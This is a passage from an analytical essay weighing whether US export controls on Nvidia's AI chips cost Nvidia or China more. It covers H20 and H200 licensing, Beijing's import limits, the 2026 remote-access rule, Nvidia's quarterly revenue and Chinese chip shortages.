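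The charge doesn't show whether China can carry on without American chips. In the last section's invented example, an H20 sells for $12,000 and costs $4,000 to make, so Nvidia loses $8,000 of profit on each one the rule stops it from making. If the Chinese customer can get a Huawei chip that does the same work for $14,000, the customer loses only $2,000, and China as a whole may lose nothing because the money goes to Huawei. But if there is no substitute, and the H20 would have earned its owner $30,000 after running costs, the customer loses $18,000. Nvidia loses $8,000 in both cases, so how China's loss compares with Nvidia's depends almost entirely on how good and how plentiful the Chinese alternatives are.

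In spring 2025, several Chinese sources thought the alternatives to the H20 were inadequate. Industry insiders told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that Huawei's Ascend chips could replace the H20 "to a considerable extent", but The Paper also described the H20 as the preferred choice of China's technology giants, according to Exovera. Caixin Global reported that Chinese companies still relied on foreign chips.

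The research firm Rhodium Group described a camp in Washington that took DeepSeek, usually cited as evidence that China can manage despite export controls, as evidence of the opposite. DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, so in this camp's view its success did not show what China could do without them. The camp wanted to restrict the H20 to limit how widely China could deploy such models. Huang said at Computex that "DeepSeek was built on Nvidia", which is hard to reconcile with his claim a week later that China's AI moves on with or without American chips.

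**Do the controls create stronger Chinese rivals?** Jianli Yang (2025), arguing in December for a total ban on H200 exports, replied that China's chip strategy already aims at self-reliance. If Beijing intends to replace Nvidia whatever Washington does, selling chips only helps China in the meantime. ITIF's own figures give this some support, since they include a Chinese government semiconductor fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. Huang told Stratechery that he had "fully expected China to be there every step of the way", although he was sure the controls had spurred it on.

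ITIF answers that controls add to an existing incentive, because Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. That seems right, but it does not show how much faster Chinese chipmakers progress as a result. A technology policy expert argued in August 2025 that the controls had so far helped American chip companies stay ahead of Chinese ones, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025).

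Yu Xiekang, an executive at the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told the state-run Beijing Business Daily in spring 2025 that the export restrictions would put enormous pressure on China's chip industry in the short term but force it to develop faster in the long run, Exovera reported. If Yu was right, the stronger claim could be false for the first few years and become true later.

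## July 2025 to November 2026: what happened to Nvidia and to China

From August 2025, both Washington and Beijing were keeping Nvidia's chips out of China. When Beijing blocks a purchase, neither Nvidia's lost sale nor the Chinese buyer's shortage of computing power is a direct result of American export controls. Much of the later evidence is therefore less informative about the controls than it first seems.

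### Who stopped the sales

The Trump administration agreed in July 2025 to let H20 sales resume and granted some licences in August. It also proposed taking 15% of the revenue. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth under the licences, so the US government's share would have been about $9 million.

In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, so it is far better than the H20 for training models. The US began reviewing licence applications case by case in January 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the 25% was a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The chips were probably routed this way because the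 US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips had shipped. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase and held up most of them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

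The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the US had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. Beijing wanted most of these chips kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

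By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than the $10.5 billion in sales that Nvidia said it lost to the H20 rule over two quarters of 2025. But the H200, unlike the H20, has buyers outside China, so Nvidia may not lose the whole amount.

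On 17 November Kress told analysts that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the family that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions may have left Nvidia little reason to continue, but US politics had also changed. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

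Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 licences, had resigned the week before, amid reports that he was the target of a foreign intelligence effort. The board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump welcomed Huang's return but asked the company to continue investigating its own compliance with export controls. Nvidia has announced nothing since his return that reverses the halt in shipments, which began while he was away.

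| Period | What happened | Who held back the sales |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 and grants none | Washington |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Washington licenses some H20s, and Beijing discourages purchases | Probably Beijing for the most part |
| January to May 2026 | Washington reviews H200 applications and approves about ten buyers | Both |
| May to October 2026 | Beijing approves small quantities of H200s | Beijing |
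| November 2026 | Nvidia stops licensed shipments | Nvidia, for reasons it has not given |
| Throughout | Washington bars Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | Washington |

The item in the last row could cost Nvidia the most, because Chinese buyers badly want Blackwell chips. No one knows how many Beijing would let them buy.

### The new rule on renting chips abroad

Two days before Kress announced the halt, BIS released a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over the internet from another country. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November.

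Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train large models. Networked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several linked sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

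The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers that have American headquarters. Nvidia went further than the rule required and told manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to the four South-east Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Any sales lost there would therefore result partly from the rule and partly from Nvidia's own decision. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary.

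Before November, renting reduced the controls' effect on both Chinese companies and Nvidia. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import, and Nvidia still earned money by selling them to the Malaysian data centre. Some of the revenue that Nvidia seemed to lose in China was therefore probably recorded under other countries. The new rule threatens both that revenue and the Chinese companies' access to the chips.

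### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than two and a half times its revenue in the quarter when it took the H20 charge.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Sales of H20s and other licensed Hopper chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | None |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $50 million |
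| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | About $10 million |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | Very small, judging by Kessler's testimony |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | Very small, judging by Kessler's testimony |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion |

The right-hand column excludes some of Nvidia's sales in China, such as gaming chips. The January 2026 figure is the $60 million Nvidia earned under the H20 licences minus the $50 million from the previous quarter.

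These chips fell from about 10% of Nvidia's revenue to about 2%, but the company's operating income (profit before tax and investment gains) rose from $21.6 billion in the first of these quarters to $77.5 billion in the last. Even with the $4.5 billion H20 charge added back to the first figure, operating income nearly tripled.

Nvidia also stopped including Chinese data-centre computing revenue in its forecasts. In February 2026 it forecast total revenue of $78 billion for the following quarter, and actual revenue was $81.6 billion. In August it forecast $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, on the same basis. Excluding $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, revenue was $113.4 billion, above the top of that range.

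This is strong evidence that the controls did not cripple Nvidia, but they may still have cost it a lot of money. Nobody can observe what the company would have earned if the Chinese market had been open to it.

Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to July 2025. If it could have sold that much in each of the six quarters since the charge, it would have sold $48 billion. Its actual sales were about $2.5 billion, so a rough upper estimate of the lost revenue is around $45 billion. That would have added about 10% to Nvidia's total revenue of $465 billion over those quarters. At a gross margin of 70%, the lost profit would be about $32 billion, or seven times the H20 charge.

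The true figure could be much lower. If Nvidia was short of manufacturing capacity, as the Institute for Progress argued, the loss would be close to zero. Nvidia's fast growth fits this explanation well, but it could also mean that its suppliers had room to expand further. Beijing might have discouraged purchases whatever Washington did, in which case American rules caused only part of the loss.

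It could also be higher. Huang's estimate of a $50 billion Chinese market is $12.5 billion a quarter, and with no American controls at all Nvidia could have sold Blackwell chips there, which cost far more than H20s. The range is so wide that the revenue figures are nearly useless for estimating the cost of the controls. They are better evidence against the claim that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to pay for its next generation of chips. Nvidia has sold very little there for a year and a half, but its spending on research and development rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025 to $7.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

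Nvidia's growth also does not help other American chipmakers, such as AMD, which expected to lose sales to the 2025 controls too.

### Shortages in China

The clearest sign of a shortage is the price of chips on China's unofficial market. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026 sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are asking prices and come from one unnamed person. Some of the increase may reflect worldwide demand for AI chips. But the price probably would not have tripled if Chinese companies could easily get something as good.

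Chinese companies have also been buying weaker chips in large numbers. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, an Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list prices, the cards were worth over $35 billion.

That order suggests that three of China's richest technology companies could not get enough computing power from Chinese suppliers, or did not want to rely on them. It also suggests that Nvidia has not lost the Chinese market as completely as Huang implied when he told investors that its share had fallen from 95% to zero. If Nvidia fills the whole order at close to list price, the revenue would be about 70% of Huang's $50 billion estimate for the entire market. But the order may not be filled, since Beijing has stopped Nvidia's sales before.

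American controls caused most of the shortage in spring 2025, because Washington had stopped H20 sales that Chinese companies wanted. By autumn 2026 the shortage was at least partly Beijing's choice, because the Chinese government could have let in the H200s that were in Hong Kong. Those chips had about three times the total processing performance of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered in early 2025.

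Nvidia's supporters can cite Beijing's rejection of chips that Chinese companies want as evidence for their side, since Beijing presumably thinks China can manage without them. But Beijing may instead believe that the shortage hurts, and accept it because relying on American chips would leave China exposed the next time Washington changes its mind. That would be a reasonable worry, since Washington did so more than once in 2025. In that case, the export controls are still indirectly causing some of the shortage.

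Beijing's rationing of Nvidia's chips suggests that it sees a gap in quality between them and Chinese ones. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. This is roughly what one would expect if Chinese chips were good enough to run models but not yet to train the best ones. Reuters reported that the H200 had capabilities that Chinese alternatives had yet to match, especially when combined with Nvidia's software.

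### Gains for Chinese chipmakers

Chinese chipmakers have clearly gained customers. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the August deliveries came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips already dominated the market.

But market share is a poor measure of how much stronger these companies have become. A country might buy 100 AI chips a year, 60 from Nvidia and 40 from local firms. If Nvidia's sales stop and the local firms make no more chips than before, their share rises from 40% to 100%, while the country gets 60% less new computing power. Local firms could also reach 100% by increasing production to 100 chips, which would be very bad for Nvidia and for the controls.

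China in 2026 is probably somewhere between the two. Rising prices and the RTX order suggest that local firms have not filled the gap, at least for the most demanding work. But Beijing's instruction to use Chinese processors for inference gives Chinese chipmakers a large protected market, and inference takes up a growing share of computing as more people use AI. Money from those sales can pay for better chips later. Huang and ITIF warned that American controls would lead to this outcome, but Beijing's import limits are now causing much of it.

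### Dollars and computing power

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to say whether the controls have hurt Nvidia or China more, because Nvidia has lost money while China has mostly lost computing power that its companies would have used to train models and serve customers. There is no agreed way to convert that lost computing power into dollars.

Prices on the unofficial market seem to give an estimate of China's loss. An H200 server costs about 4 million yuan more than it did a year earlier, or 500,000 yuan more per chip. Multiplying that by the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong gives 300 billion yuan, about $45 billion. By coincidence, this almost equals the upper estimate of Nvidia's lost revenue, so one might conclude that the two sides have suffered equally.

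The calculation doesn't work. The price is high because so few H200s are on sale, and it would collapse if 600,000 more arrived. Much of the extra money goes to Chinese middlemen, so China as a whole does not lose it. The price also reflects only what a chip is worth to its buyer, so it leaves out the loss to thousands of other Chinese businesses, or to the Chinese military, if a shortage delays a model that would have helped them. And the $45 billion on Nvidia's side is revenue, not profit.

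Computing power can also be measured in more than one way. By total processing performance, 200,000 H200s are worth about 1.3 million H20s, so the limited purchases that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve could replace the whole 2025 order. By memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is generating answers, they are worth less than a fifth of that order. The purchases would make up the loss for a company training a new model, but a company serving a popular chatbot would still be far short of what it needed.

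The two countries also want different things from the chips. The US government restricted the H20 because of what Chinese supercomputers might do with it, and it might give up $32 billion of Nvidia's profit to delay a Chinese military system by a year. Nvidia's shareholders would probably disagree that the delay is worth that much, and neither Nvidia's accounts nor the price of a server in Shenzhen can measure the value of that delay.
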